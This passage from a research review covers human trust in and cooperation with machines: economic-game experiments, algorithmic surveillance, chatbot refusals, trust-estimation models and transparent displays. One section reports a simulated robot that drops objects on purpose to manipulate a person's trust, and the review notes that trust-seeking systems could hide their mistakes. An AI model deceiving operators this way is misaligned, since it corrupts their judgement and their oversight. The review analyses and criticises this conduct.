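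The label had no detectable effect in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whatever the partner had done before. Participants seem to have responded less generously to the same moves when they thought a bot had made them. If they had expected bots to betray them, they should have cooperated less from the first round, although the experiment could have missed a small difference there.

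The bot's algorithm also kept a running estimate of the payoff it could get from its partner. This estimate fell during the game, and fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot. The algorithm becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation as the estimate falls, so people's bias against the bot could have made it less cooperative. A machine that computes artificial trust in its operator could get into the same loop if it treats her caution towards it as evidence that she is unreliable.

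### Exploiting a machine one trusts

People may cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to betray them, or because they don't mind betraying it. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that can distinguish these reasons, reported in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. They had 600 people in Japan play one of two games once, with either a person or an AI, and compared them with 604 people from an earlier study in the United States.

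In one trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives each player 30 points, or pass the choice to the second player. The second player then either shares, so that each gets 70 points, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. The first player needs trust to pass the choice, but the second player needs none, because the first player has already taken the risk.

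| | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First players who passed the choice | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Second players who shared | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |

Americans trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a person, but they cheated it far more often. Suspicion cannot explain this difference, since the players who moved second knew that the AI had already cooperated. A lack of guilt is a better explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had taken advantage of the AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 2.5 for Japanese participants who had done the same.

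Karpus and colleagues conclude that this exploitation is absent in Japan, but their data support only the weaker claim that it is smaller there. Japanese second players also shared less often with the AI than with people. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The participants in both countries were online volunteers playing for small sums, so the results are weak evidence of how a Japanese or American operator would treat a machine at work.

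### When an AI chooses for another person

In many real cases, a machine acts for somebody, so cheating the machine means cheating that person. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. Their 3,552 online participants played five two-player games in which one player either could or had to let ChatGPT decide, and both players received real money based on the outcome.

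*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that cooperation, trust and fairness all fell when participants knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other player. They expected it to be selfish and acted defensively, although it usually made generous choices. In the stag hunt, for example, two players earn the most if both hunt a stag, but a player who tries this alone gets nothing. Participants who expected no help from ChatGPT tended to settle for a hare, which they could catch alone. ChatGPT's own choices reduced earnings only in a game where both players had to pick the same item from a list, because it rarely picked the popular one.

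This result is closer to suspicion than the American trust-game results, because participants expected bad behaviour. But expecting an agent to be selfish is distrust, which doesn't require thinking that anyone means harm. Some of the reaction may not even have been distrust. A player dividing a pot of money might offer a program less because she thinks it will accept any offer above zero.

Participants who did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding behaved as they would with a person, so uncertainty about the partner was not enough to reduce cooperation. When participants could delegate their own decisions to ChatGPT, they did so about 40% of the time, and more often when the other player would not find out.

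All the games lasted one round, so participants had no chance to learn that ChatGPT was generous. The result may therefore not apply to operators, who usually have months to learn how a machine behaves. But experience may not be enough to remove the bias, which persisted after 50 rounds with a cooperative bot in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment.

### Do people return a robot's trust?

Some researchers argue that trust between people and machines cannot be understood from one side only. *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* (2021) points out that trust among people depends on reciprocity, and argues that research on robots has focused on whether they perform reliably. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) defines trust as a mutual commitment. Researchers can test whether people treat a robot better when it shows confidence in them, whatever that attitude is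 called.

Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) tested this in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*. Two red dots appeared briefly on a tablet, and participants tried to reproduce the distance between them. They then saw a partner's estimate and could move their answer towards it. Some participants believed the partner was a humanoid robot called iCub, which they had met beforehand, and others believed it was a computer. The same algorithm produced both partners' estimates. Judging from the published test statistics, each group had about 25 people.

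The robot or computer partner was more accurate than every participant. Without feedback on accuracy, participants didn't realise this, and moved their answers only 35% of the way towards the robot's and 26% of the way towards the computer's.

Next, the partner took turns making the final decision. In one condition it moved a long way towards the participant's estimate, and in the other it barely moved. People usually give more weight to another person's advice when that person has listened to theirs.

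Participants did not reciprocate when the robot deferred to them, apparently because they took its deference as a sign of incompetence. Their first estimates became less accurate and moved further from the robot's. But they gave its answers as much weight as before in their final decisions, which they believed the robot could see. Zonca and colleagues suggest that participants had lost confidence in the robot but did not want to show it.

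Participants may have been showing the robot a kind of politeness, but the evidence for this is weak. They gave its answers less weight near the end, once they knew they would not meet it again. The drop was 3.4 percentage points with the robot and 1.6 with the computer, and the difference between these drops was not statistically significant.

The result more relevant to suspicion is that when a robot largely ignored participants' answers, they still gave its answers about as much weight as before, and when a computer did the same, they gave its answers slightly more. A machine can therefore show that it puts little weight on a person's judgement without losing influence over her, at least when little depends on the answer. But participants could easily have thought that the machine was merely confident in its own eyesight, and nothing suggested that it doubted their honesty.

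### Stingy agents

Chiou studied a task in which an uncooperative partner could do more damage. Participants managed the rooms and staff of a simulated hospital, while an automated agent managed a neighbouring one. Each could ask the other for doctors, nurses or surgeons. One hospital was always busy while the other was quiet, so both could treat more patients if they shared staff.

Each participant worked with two versions of the agent. When the agent had one or two patients waiting, the cooperative version granted every request it could and the uncooperative version granted half. When the agent had five or six patients waiting, the cooperative version granted half and the uncooperative version refused every time. The uncooperative version also asked for staff without checking whether the participant had any. A coloured signal showed participants roughly how long the agent's queue was, so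 they had some basis for judging whether a refusal was necessary.

Chiou ran two experiments of this kind with 36 people each. In the experiment that began with a quiet period for the participant, people granted 36% of the requests they could meet from the cooperative agent and 23% of those from the uncooperative agent. In both experiments, the two hospitals together treated fewer patients when the agent was uncooperative.

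This looks like retaliation, but scarcity may explain some of it, because a participant who receives fewer nurses has fewer to lend. In the same experiment, participants gave the uncooperative agent about 10% more staff than they had received from it, and gave the cooperative agent about 19% fewer. They also kept asking the uncooperative agent for staff, more often than they asked the cooperative one. People who had concluded that a partner was acting against them would probably have stopped asking.

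In a third experiment, with 50 people, each side could hand over staff without waiting for a request. This increased staff transfers and raised joint scores. Participants also gave staff at more useful times when the agent was cooperative. The way a system lets people exchange help may therefore matter, as well as how readily the machine gives it.

### Failing robots

People may give a machine less help after it fails. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people play a computer game in which they and a virtual robot moved boxes out of a house. Light boxes needed one carrier and heavy boxes needed two. A person could move a medium box alone, but only at a thirtieth of the usual speed.

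Each participant played twice. For half of them, the robot worked properly both times. For the others, it was programmed to fail in the second game by breaking eight boxes, putting four in the wrong place and going for three out of order.

| Average | Working robot, game 1 | Working robot, game 2 | Failing robot, game 1 | Failing robot, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
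| Participant's rating of own trustworthiness | 48 | 59 | 46 | 31 |
| Seconds to respond to the robot's call for help | 12 | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| Participant's own calls for help | 6.2 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 4.9 |

Participants trusted the robot much less when it failed. They also took longer to help it and rated themselves as less trustworthy partners, though both effects were barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). They called on the robot less often and carried a smaller share of boxes with it, but those changes were not significant.

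Centeio Jorge and colleagues conclude that the robot's failures made people less trustworthy, but acknowledge that some of the behaviour may have been an attempt to be efficient. That seems to me the more natural explanation for the slow responses. If a robot keeps breaking boxes, a sensible player will avoid carrying boxes with it and concentrate on the light ones. This refusal is appropriate, and the team would do worse if the player kept helping the robot out of loyalty.

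A robot that scored its users by timing their responses would rate this player as unreliable, although she had only reacted to its errors.

### Restrictions that signal distrust

A restriction can reduce cooperation by limiting what a person can do, or by leading her to think that somebody expects the worst of her. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld separated these two effects in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006).

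In one experiment, students played a game as workers and managers. The worker had 120 points and decided how many to give the manager, who received two points for each one given. Before the worker decided, the manager could require a minimum or leave the worker free to give nothing. When managers could require a minimum of 10 points, workers gave an average of about 23 points if the manager left them free and about 17.5 if the manager imposed the minimum. Many workers who gave less when it was imposed said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

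A selfish worker gives more under control, because she would otherwise give nothing. The average fell because workers who were more generous cut their contributions, often to the minimum. When the minimum was 20 points, the averages with and without control were close, because the higher minimum made up for most of what the generous workers withheld.

Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the rules set the minimum at 10 points and the manager had no say. Workers gave more in this version than when a manager chose the same minimum. They were equally restricted, so the difference must have come from what the manager's choice implied. Of the experiments in this section, this comes closest to isolating the effect of feeling distrusted. But a manager who imposes a minimum may suspect the worker only of selfishness, which is milder than suspecting malice.

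In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with new groups of students. They also found that people held back under control, but the effect was weaker and usually not large enough to make imposing the minimum counterproductive.

If the finding carries over to machines, operators would probably mind a general restriction less than a personal one. A pump controller that limits everyone to safe speeds is like a minimum set by the rules, while one that narrows the limits for a single operator because of her record is like one chosen by a manager. The effect might be weaker with a machine, since it doesn't form opinions of her in the ordinary sense, or it might be just as strong because she blames the people who programmed it. Researchers could test this by repeating the game with the same minimum, but telling some workers that a manager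 imposed it, others that an algorithm imposed it after scoring their past behaviour, and others that it was a fixed rule.

### Surveillance by an algorithm

People may react differently to monitoring by an algorithm than by a human, even if the monitoring restricts nothing. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, compared the two in four studies. They expected people to feel more constrained by an algorithm because people tend to think it will judge their behaviour out of context.

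In two of the studies, students joined a video call and thought of ideas for a theme park. The researchers told them that either a research assistant or an AI was monitoring their work. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone on a similar task.

| | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Criticised the monitoring, study of 157 students | 31% | 7% |
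| Ideas per student, study of 157 students | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Criticised the monitoring, study of 117 students | 12% | 0% |
| Ideas per student, study of 117 students | 6.2 | 7.7 |

The smaller study is the better test because its two conditions were almost identical apart from the name on the screen. In the larger study, the human monitor joined the call to deliver the message in person, while the supposed AI stayed on the call throughout and sent text. Students in the smaller study still produced about 20% fewer ideas when monitored by the algorithm.

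Schlund and Zitek interpret the lower output as resistance. Students who believed an algorithm was watching also reported less autonomy, which seemed to explain their extra criticism. But it did not explain their lower output, so the students may not have been resisting. They might have been distracted by wondering how the AI worked, or have written down fewer odd ideas because they doubted it would understand them. Every student was under surveillance, so these studies also can't show how much people would have produced unwatched.

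In the remaining two studies, online participants reported their reactions but did no task. When 107 people recalled being monitored, they reported less autonomy and more desire to resist if the monitor was an algorithm. Another 814 imagined working in a call centre where either an algorithm or a person evaluated their calls. Those evaluated by an algorithm expected less autonomy and were slightly more inclined to quit, though the difference in quitting was not quite significant. Neither difference appeared when the purpose of the evaluation was to give them feedback for their own development.

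This suggests that people object less to the algorithm itself than to what somebody will do with its output. However, students in both conditions received the same message about having too few ideas, which implied low effort or poor ability. The studies therefore show how people react to the same mild complaint from different judges, not how they react to an accusation.

### Refusals by language models

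A chatbot's refusal can sound like an accusation. If a nurse asks a language model what dose of a sedative would be fatal, and it replies that it cannot help anyone cause harm, she may conclude that it suspects her of planning to poison someone.

Studies of refusals have mostly compared how they are worded. In *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), participants rated brief, unexplained refusals as more frustrating and less appropriate than other kinds, and generally preferred refusals that steered them towards something else. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated responses to various requests. A response that gave general information but left out the dangerous details drew less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. Whether the user in the scenario had a good or bad motive made little difference.

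A flat refusal withholds help and hints that the user has bad intent. A partial answer does less of both, so these results can't show how much of the annoyance came from feeling suspected. A cleaner test would give everyone the same refusal with a different reason. The model could tell some nurses that it refuses such questions from everyone, and tell others that their question suggests they might hurt somebody. Because ratings of a response don't measure cooperation, researchers would also need to measure what the nurses did next, such as whether they explained their purpose, lied about it or took the question elsewhere.

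### How much applies to safety-critical work?

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Partner's type and label | Online workers |
| Karpus and colleagues | Human or AI partner | Online workers in Japan and the US |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Use and disclosure of AI | Online participants |
| Zonca and colleagues | How far a robot or computer deferred | Laboratory participants |
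| Chiou | The agent's generosity | People living near a university |
| Centeio Jorge and colleagues | Whether the robot failed | Volunteers, mostly under 30 |
| Falk and Kosfeld | Whether a manager imposed a minimum | Students |
| Schlund and Zitek | Who monitored, and why | Students and online workers |

None of these experiments isolated the effect of people suspecting a machine, or of their believing that it suspected them. None studied people who supervise dangerous equipment for a living.

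Almost no evidence isolates how operators in safety-critical work respond when they believe a machine is suspicious of them. Air Force officers who supervised an unmanned vehicle under simulated attack made worse decisions when they were more suspicious, but the experiment did not measure cooperation. F-16 pilots have generally accepted automatic takeovers, but their system acts on the flight path and does not judge the pilot. Designers can therefore only guess whether operators will rebel against a suspicious machine or won't mind it.

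The games could overstate or understate how much suspicion reduces an operator's cooperation. A player in a prisoner's dilemma can defect without breaking any rule, but an operator has duties. British railway signallers monitored their automatic route setter regularly whether or not they trusted it much, and a sense of duty might similarly keep an operator cooperating when she is under suspicion. However, an operator could lose her job over her score, while an online worker risks only a dollar or two. She may respond by hiding mistakes from the system, which would be hard to detect and could be more dangerous than open refusal. She may also become more careful to clear her name, in which case suspicion would increase cooperation, at least for a while.

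A simulator experiment could begin to settle whether suspicion reduces cooperation. Trained operators would run a plant, and at the same point in every session the controller would block manual mode for ten minutes. It would tell some operators that a valve was under maintenance, others that their recent manual runs had been poor, and others that commands from their account looked like sabotage. The restriction would be identical, so any difference in behaviour would come from the reason given. The researchers would ask the operators whether they felt suspected, and of what, and record whether they answered the controller's requests, reported their own errors and tried to get around the block. The block should also be justified in some sessions and mistaken in others, because an operator who works around a mistaken block may be doing the right thing for the plant.

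## Can a system estimate its operator's trust and adapt to it?

A controller that could estimate its operator's trust might show her more evidence when she trusts it too little and prompt her to check more often when she trusts it too much. Artificial trust, by contrast, is the machine's trust in the person.

The controller has to infer the operator's trust from its own successes and failures, her takeovers and response times and, with a camera, where she looks. It can also ask her to rate her trust, but not after every batch. Engineers therefore collect frequent ratings in an experiment and fit a model that links the ratings to events the controller can log. The model then estimates trust when ratings are rare.

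### Linear models

The simplest models update trust with a linear equation:

trust(*k* + 1) = *a* × trust(*k*) + *b* × performance(*k*) + *c*

Here *k* is the time step, *a* is how much trust carries over, *b* is how strongly trust responds to the machine's performance, and *c* is a steady drift. A second equation can link trust to something visible, such as how the operator intervenes. Engineers call the pair a linear state-space model. Lee and Moray's time-series equation is an early, similar model. Jeevanandam and Jain use the same form for drivers, with construction zones in place of performance.

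If *b* has a single value, a bad result lowers trust exactly as much as an equally good one raises it, but most people don't respond that way. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, therefore used two sets of coefficients, one for when the machine performs worse than a supervisor would expect from its record and one for when it performs at least as well as expected.

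The 51 participants supervised simulated robots that searched for 30 survivors. Participants chose how widely the robots spread out, reported rises and falls in their trust, and also did subtraction problems. The researchers fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested it on the second. They sorted participants into three groups: 59% gained and lost trust at similar speeds, 33% lost it faster than they gained it, and 8% gained it faster than they lost it.

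For the last two groups, a model fitted to the whole group had a lower maximum error than the models fitted to individuals. Williams and colleagues think the individual models were fitted to quirks of the first session that did not recur in the second. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the groups, because the worst error among a few people will usually be smaller than the worst among everyone. It is also odd that both values of *b* were negative for the group that lost trust quickly, because this means better performance lowers predicted trust.

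### Bayesian networks

A dynamic Bayesian network gives a probability for each possible level of trust instead of a single value. The best-known example is OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek published in 2015. According to *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), it uses four kinds of evidence: whether the robot succeeded, whether the person intervened, whether she reported a change in trust, and her occasional ratings. In general form, such a network updates its estimate like this:

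new belief in trust level *T*′ ∝ P(behaviour | *T*′) × Σ P(*T*′ | *T*, performance) × old belief in *T*

The sum over all the earlier trust levels *T* predicts how the machine's latest result has changed trust. The first factor then corrects this prediction using what the operator did.

Suppose an operator's trust in the pump controller is either high or low, and the system estimates a 70% chance that it is high. The controller then makes an error. If high trust stays high after an error 80% of the time, and low trust becomes high 5% of the time, the estimate falls to 57.5% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05). Suppose also that the operator takes over after an error 10% of the time if her trust is high and 60% of the time if it is low. The estimate then drops to 18% if she takes over and rises to 75% if she leaves the controller running.

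The operator's behaviour changes this estimate more than the error does, so the result depends heavily on the assumed takeover rates. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) combined OPTIMo with Lee and Moray's equation to estimate trust in each of several robots.

### Beta-distribution models

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treated trust as a kind of weighted count of good and bad experiences. They described it with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1 that two numbers, α and β, determine. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

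trust = α / (α + β)

In the example below, a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 3 to β.

| | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After one failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| After twelve successes in a row | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| After another failure | 20 | 8 | 0.71 |

It takes twelve successes to make up for the first failure. The next failure lowers trust about half as much, because it is weighed against more experience. The model reproduces three findings about trust: it depends on its previous level, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience. For a machine that succeeds in a share *r* of its tasks, predicted trust approaches *r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*), where *s* and *f* are the amounts that a success and a failure add. With the values above, trust in a machine that succeeds 90% of the time would settle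 at 0.75.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. The drones' threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the researchers learned typical values from the other 38 people's data. They then gave the model the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

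The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for a version of OPTIMo. The researchers had removed OPTIMo's information about the person's behaviour, so this was not a full test of it. A more basic comparison would be with a forecast that repeats the last rating, which may be hard to beat once trust has settled.

The model described most participants well, but some people's trust swung widely and four reported almost no trust throughout. The model also lowers its estimate too slowly when a machine starts failing after a long run of successes, which matters for complacency. If the controller in the example starts at 8 and 2, runs 400 batches without an error and then spoils ten in a row, the model still predicts trust of 0.93, although few operators would trust it that much. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assumed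 the machine's ability never changes. They also assumed that every task ends in a clear success or failure, which *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) relaxes by updating the estimate during a task.

### Choosing actions with the estimate

Engineers often use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, to choose a machine's actions based on an estimate of trust. It needs a list of hidden states (such as high and low trust), the actions the machine can take, the probability that each action changes the state, the probability of each visible response in each state, and a reward for each outcome. The machine keeps updating its estimate of how likely each hidden state is and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the whole job. An action with a small immediate reward may therefore be worth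 taking because it changes or reveals the operator's trust. *When To Seek Help* (2024) applies trust models to a robot's decision about when to ask its supervisor for help.

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues built a POMDP for a robot arm that clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. As the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object herself. The team earns 1 point if the robot moves a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It loses nothing if the robot drops a bottle, 4 points if it drops the can and 9 if it drops the glass. If the person steps in, the team scores zero for that object.

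In the model, each result moves trust up or down by a linear equation. Trust then determines *b*, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with an object, and the chance that she lets it continue is:

P(let it continue) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *b* × points for success + (1 − *b*) × points for failure

| Belief that the robot will succeed | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
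| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

A person who has little trust in the robot will probably let it take a bottle but not the glass. The POMDP robot therefore moved the bottles first to build trust and left the glass until last.

Chen and colleagues compared a robot that accounted for trust with one that ignored it and started with the most valuable object. In one experiment, 201 people watched videos of the robot online and chose whether to step in. In another, 20 people worked beside a real robot. The robot dropped nothing in either experiment.

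| | Online | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with the trust-aware robot | 101 | 10 |
| Participants with the robot that ignored trust | 100 | 10 |
| Reduction in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |

Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points in both experiments. But a robot that always started with the safest objects would have cleared the table in much the same order without estimating anyone's trust. The experiments therefore show that the order matters and that a trust model can find a good one, but not that estimating each person's trust during the task adds anything.

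The evidence for including trust in the model is also weaker than it appears. Chen and colleagues fitted a second model to the same earlier data, in which people's beliefs about the robot never changed. The model with trust fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4, but it has at least three more adjustable values. If these are the best fits each model can achieve, a standard test gives about an 11% chance of an improvement this large even if trust made no difference.

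### Adapting the display

A decision aid can also influence trust by changing how much information it shows. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, studied this with a simulated search of buildings that might contain gunmen. Before each search, a robot surveyed the building and recommended light or heavy armour, and participants then chose which to wear. The robot's recommendation was right 70% of the time. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds.

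The robot's report had three levels of detail. The lowest gave only the robot's finding and recommendation, the middle added a bar showing the danger its sensors had detected, and the highest added seven thermal images that participants could inspect.

The researchers fitted a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to data from 196 online participants. Its hidden states were high or low trust and high or low workload. The model inferred trust from whether people followed the recommendation, and workload from how quickly they decided. It rewarded correct and fast decisions. Showing people more detail often increased their workload. In most situations, the highest level of detail was also the most likely to turn high trust into low trust, probably because the images exposed the robot's mistakes.

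In tests with people, Akash and colleagues then compared three control policies that varied the display's level of detail against an aid that did not adapt. They concluded that adapting the display can improve the team's performance. The hardest comparison for such a policy is with the best fixed display, because an adaptive display could beat a poor fixed one just by showing more useful detail on average.

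### Will a model work on another day or another task?

A trust model is of little use if engineers have to collect dozens of ratings for every new task. The evidence is discouraging, because models have trouble even with the same person on the same task. In Williams and colleagues' study, people reacted differently in two sessions of the same search. Jeevanandam and Jain's models also often failed on the second half of a drive. One could not predict changes in a driver's reported workload because the driver had reported no changes in the half it was trained on.

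Jeevanandam and Jain suggest using such a model to decide how early a car should ask its driver to take over. A driver whose trust is far above the level at which she would switch the automation off should get more warning, because she is less likely to be ready. They haven't yet built this into a car. Williams and colleagues also leave adapting to the supervisor's trust for future work. Nobody has yet tested whether acting on these newest models' estimates of trust helps.

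Moving to a different task is harder still. Chen and colleagues point out that their model has a single level of trust for everything the robot does, so it cannot represent an operator who trusts the arm with bottles but not with glasses.

### Is the model estimating trust?

In Akash and colleagues' model, people with high trust follow the robot's recommendation 98% of the time, and people with low trust reject it 99.7% of the time. "Trust" in this model therefore means little more than agreeing with the robot. Akash and colleagues also assumed that workload affects only how fast people respond, so if a participant agreed because she was too busy to study the images, the model would count that as trust.

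If an overloaded operator stops taking over from the pump controller, the system might mistake this for high trust and give her more detail or extra checks, which would add to her workload. Varying workload and reliability separately, as with physiological signals, would show how often the model makes this mistake.

Trust ratings could help a system estimate its operator's trust, but only if people answer honestly. *TIP* (2023), which extends the Beta model to teams with several people and robots, assumes that they do. That is reasonable in an experiment where the answer has no consequences, but an operator who knows that a low rating will trigger more warnings has a reason to give a high one.

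### Raising trust that the machine has not earned

A system rewarded for raising trust may raise it even when the trust is unwarranted. This is a real possibility, since the title of Xu's thesis, *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016), names trust-seeking as an aim. A robot can gain trust legitimately by working more carefully, but it can also do so by hiding its mistakes. In the armour task, when the robot recommended light armour after a correct recommendation, the least detailed display was best at keeping trust high. A controller that aimed for trust would therefore learn to withhold the thermal images when following bad advice was most dangerous.

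More trust would not have helped these participants. Half of the buildings contained gunmen, so when the robot recommended light armour there was still a 30% chance of meeting them. Following that advice took 9 seconds on average (3 + 0.3 × 20), while heavy armour always took 7, so a participant who saw only the recommendation should have worn heavy armour every time. The images were useful because they could show which buildings had less than a 20% chance of gunmen, low enough for light armour to be faster on average.

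The usual reply is that designers should reward something other than trust. They could reward calibration, by penalising any gap between the operator's trust and the machine's ability, or the joint performance of person and machine. *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback* (Akash, Reid and Jain, 2019) used an earlier version of the armour task to conclude that designers should reward joint performance, and found that raising trust is not always beneficial.

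Chen and colleagues and Akash and colleagues both rewarded performance in their experiments with people. Neither team rewarded calibration directly, which would be difficult because trust ratings and reliability do not share a scale. Chen and colleagues' experiments also could not show whether rewarding performance works better than rewarding trust, because their robot never failed. More trust was always deserved, so a robot designed only to increase trust might have done just as well.

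The harder case, studied in simulation, was a robot that dropped the glass nine times out of ten. The person ought to step in when it reached for the glass, so trusting it too much lost points. The robot that maximised performance reached for the can first, to test whether the person would intervene. If she didn't, it inferred that her trust was high and dropped the bottles on purpose, so that she would trust it less by the time it reached for the glass. It averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust.

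Rewarding performance prevented undeserved trust in this simulation, but not manipulation. The robot gave the person false evidence about how well it handled bottles to correct her view of how it handled glasses. It did this because it could not speak and the model had only one level of trust to adjust. An honest warning about the glass would have worked far better if she had believed it, moved the glass herself and left the rest to the robot. The team would then have scored 2.9 points (2 for the can and 0.3 for each bottle, the reduced value in this simulation).

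Designers could rule out deliberate failures and let the system choose only among truthful displays. The system could still omit true information, which sometimes helps a busy operator and sometimes keeps her from noticing a fault. Designers can use joint performance to distinguish these cases only if someone eventually finds and counts the faults.

Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them. A person who found out that the robot had dropped the bottles on purpose would have good reason to become suspicious. She might then wonder whether each later failure was real, and a model that treats every failure as evidence of the robot's ability would no longer predict her trust.

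## Which designs help operators trust and distrust in the right places?

An operator needs to accept good advice and reject bad advice, and a design that helps with one may not help with the other. For example, a display that makes every recommendation look well reasoned may lead her to accept more bad advice as well as more good advice.

### Showing what the automation is doing and why

Designers call automation transparent if its operators can see what it is doing and why. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a common model with three levels of transparency. For a milk pump's controller, the first level might show that the controller is slowing the pump to bring the flow down to its set value. The second adds the reason, such as the flow sensor having read high for a minute. The third adds the expected outcome and its uncertainty,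 such as a return to normal within 30 seconds unless the milk is thickening. An operator who knows this can judge the controller's method as well as its record, and may foresee a failure.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested the idea with 131 students. In each of 200 missions, the students had to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and to adjust for conditions on the route, such as rain. An automated recommender picked the better vehicle 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the display also included bar graphs showing how the recommender had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account.

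| | Less transparent display | More transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time to make a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

These rates imply about four more correct decisions in every 100 missions, almost all from accepting good advice. However, with the recommender and the less transparent display, students chose correctly only about as often as they had in practice missions without any advice, about 83% of the time.

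The more transparent display showed the recommender's errors. If the recommender had left out the rain, for example, the graph had no rain symbol. But students could notice this only by comparing the graph with the map. Those who looked only at the graph saw a coherent argument for the wrong vehicle, which may be why the graphs did not help students reject bad advice.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments with this task and found the same pattern. More transparent displays helped people accept correct advice but did not help them reject wrong advice, and made them more inclined to agree with the recommender. In an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which both papers cite, people with more transparent automation rejected wrong advice less often.

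Evidence from professionals is also mixed. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Transparency appeared to help in the two experiments on automation that acts on individual components, such as controllers and interlocks. It did not help in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays. A display can show nearly everything relevant about a controller, which has one goal, but has to leave out more about a long procedure. If that explains the difference, transparency will be hardest to achieve for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

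Component-level automation can do great harm when it is hidden. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* treats the crashes as a catastrophic failure of transparency.

Extra information takes time to read, and transparency does not seem to make up for the errors people make when they are rushed or have a second task. Designers could let operators choose when to see the detail. In two experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose the more transparent display for each mission, and they did so 41% of the time. In the first experiment, students chose it more often for missions they found difficult. Larger financial penalties for mistakes did not lead them to choose it more often in either experiment. Having the choice did not improve their accuracy, but this is weak evidence against offering it, because always showing the detail did not clearly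 improve accuracy in these experiments either.

### Explaining the method in advance

Designers can also explain how an aid works before anyone uses it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students used an aid that was right 87.5% of the time to steer a ship away from collisions. In a previous study, students followed 89% of a similar aid's advice to turn right but only 63% of its advice to turn left. Turning left broke a rule of navigation they had learned, although it was sometimes safer.

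Pharmer and colleagues built the rule into the aid's calculation and told 72 new students that the aid now included it. These students followed the advice more often and steered more safely than those in the previous study. But the aid had changed along with the instructions, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the explanation.

An explanation like this removes a reason for rejecting advice. That helps when the advice is right, but it may lead people to accept wrong advice they would otherwise have questioned. An explanation is safer if it includes a claim that the operator can compare with other evidence. "I took the rain into account" is not very useful, but "I reduced this vehicle's speed by 10% for rain on the northern road" gives the operator something to look up on the map.

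### Advice and alarms that state their confidence

Even an automated adviser with a good average record will be more reliable in some cases than in others. If it displays a confidence level with each piece of advice, the operator can check more closely when confidence is low.

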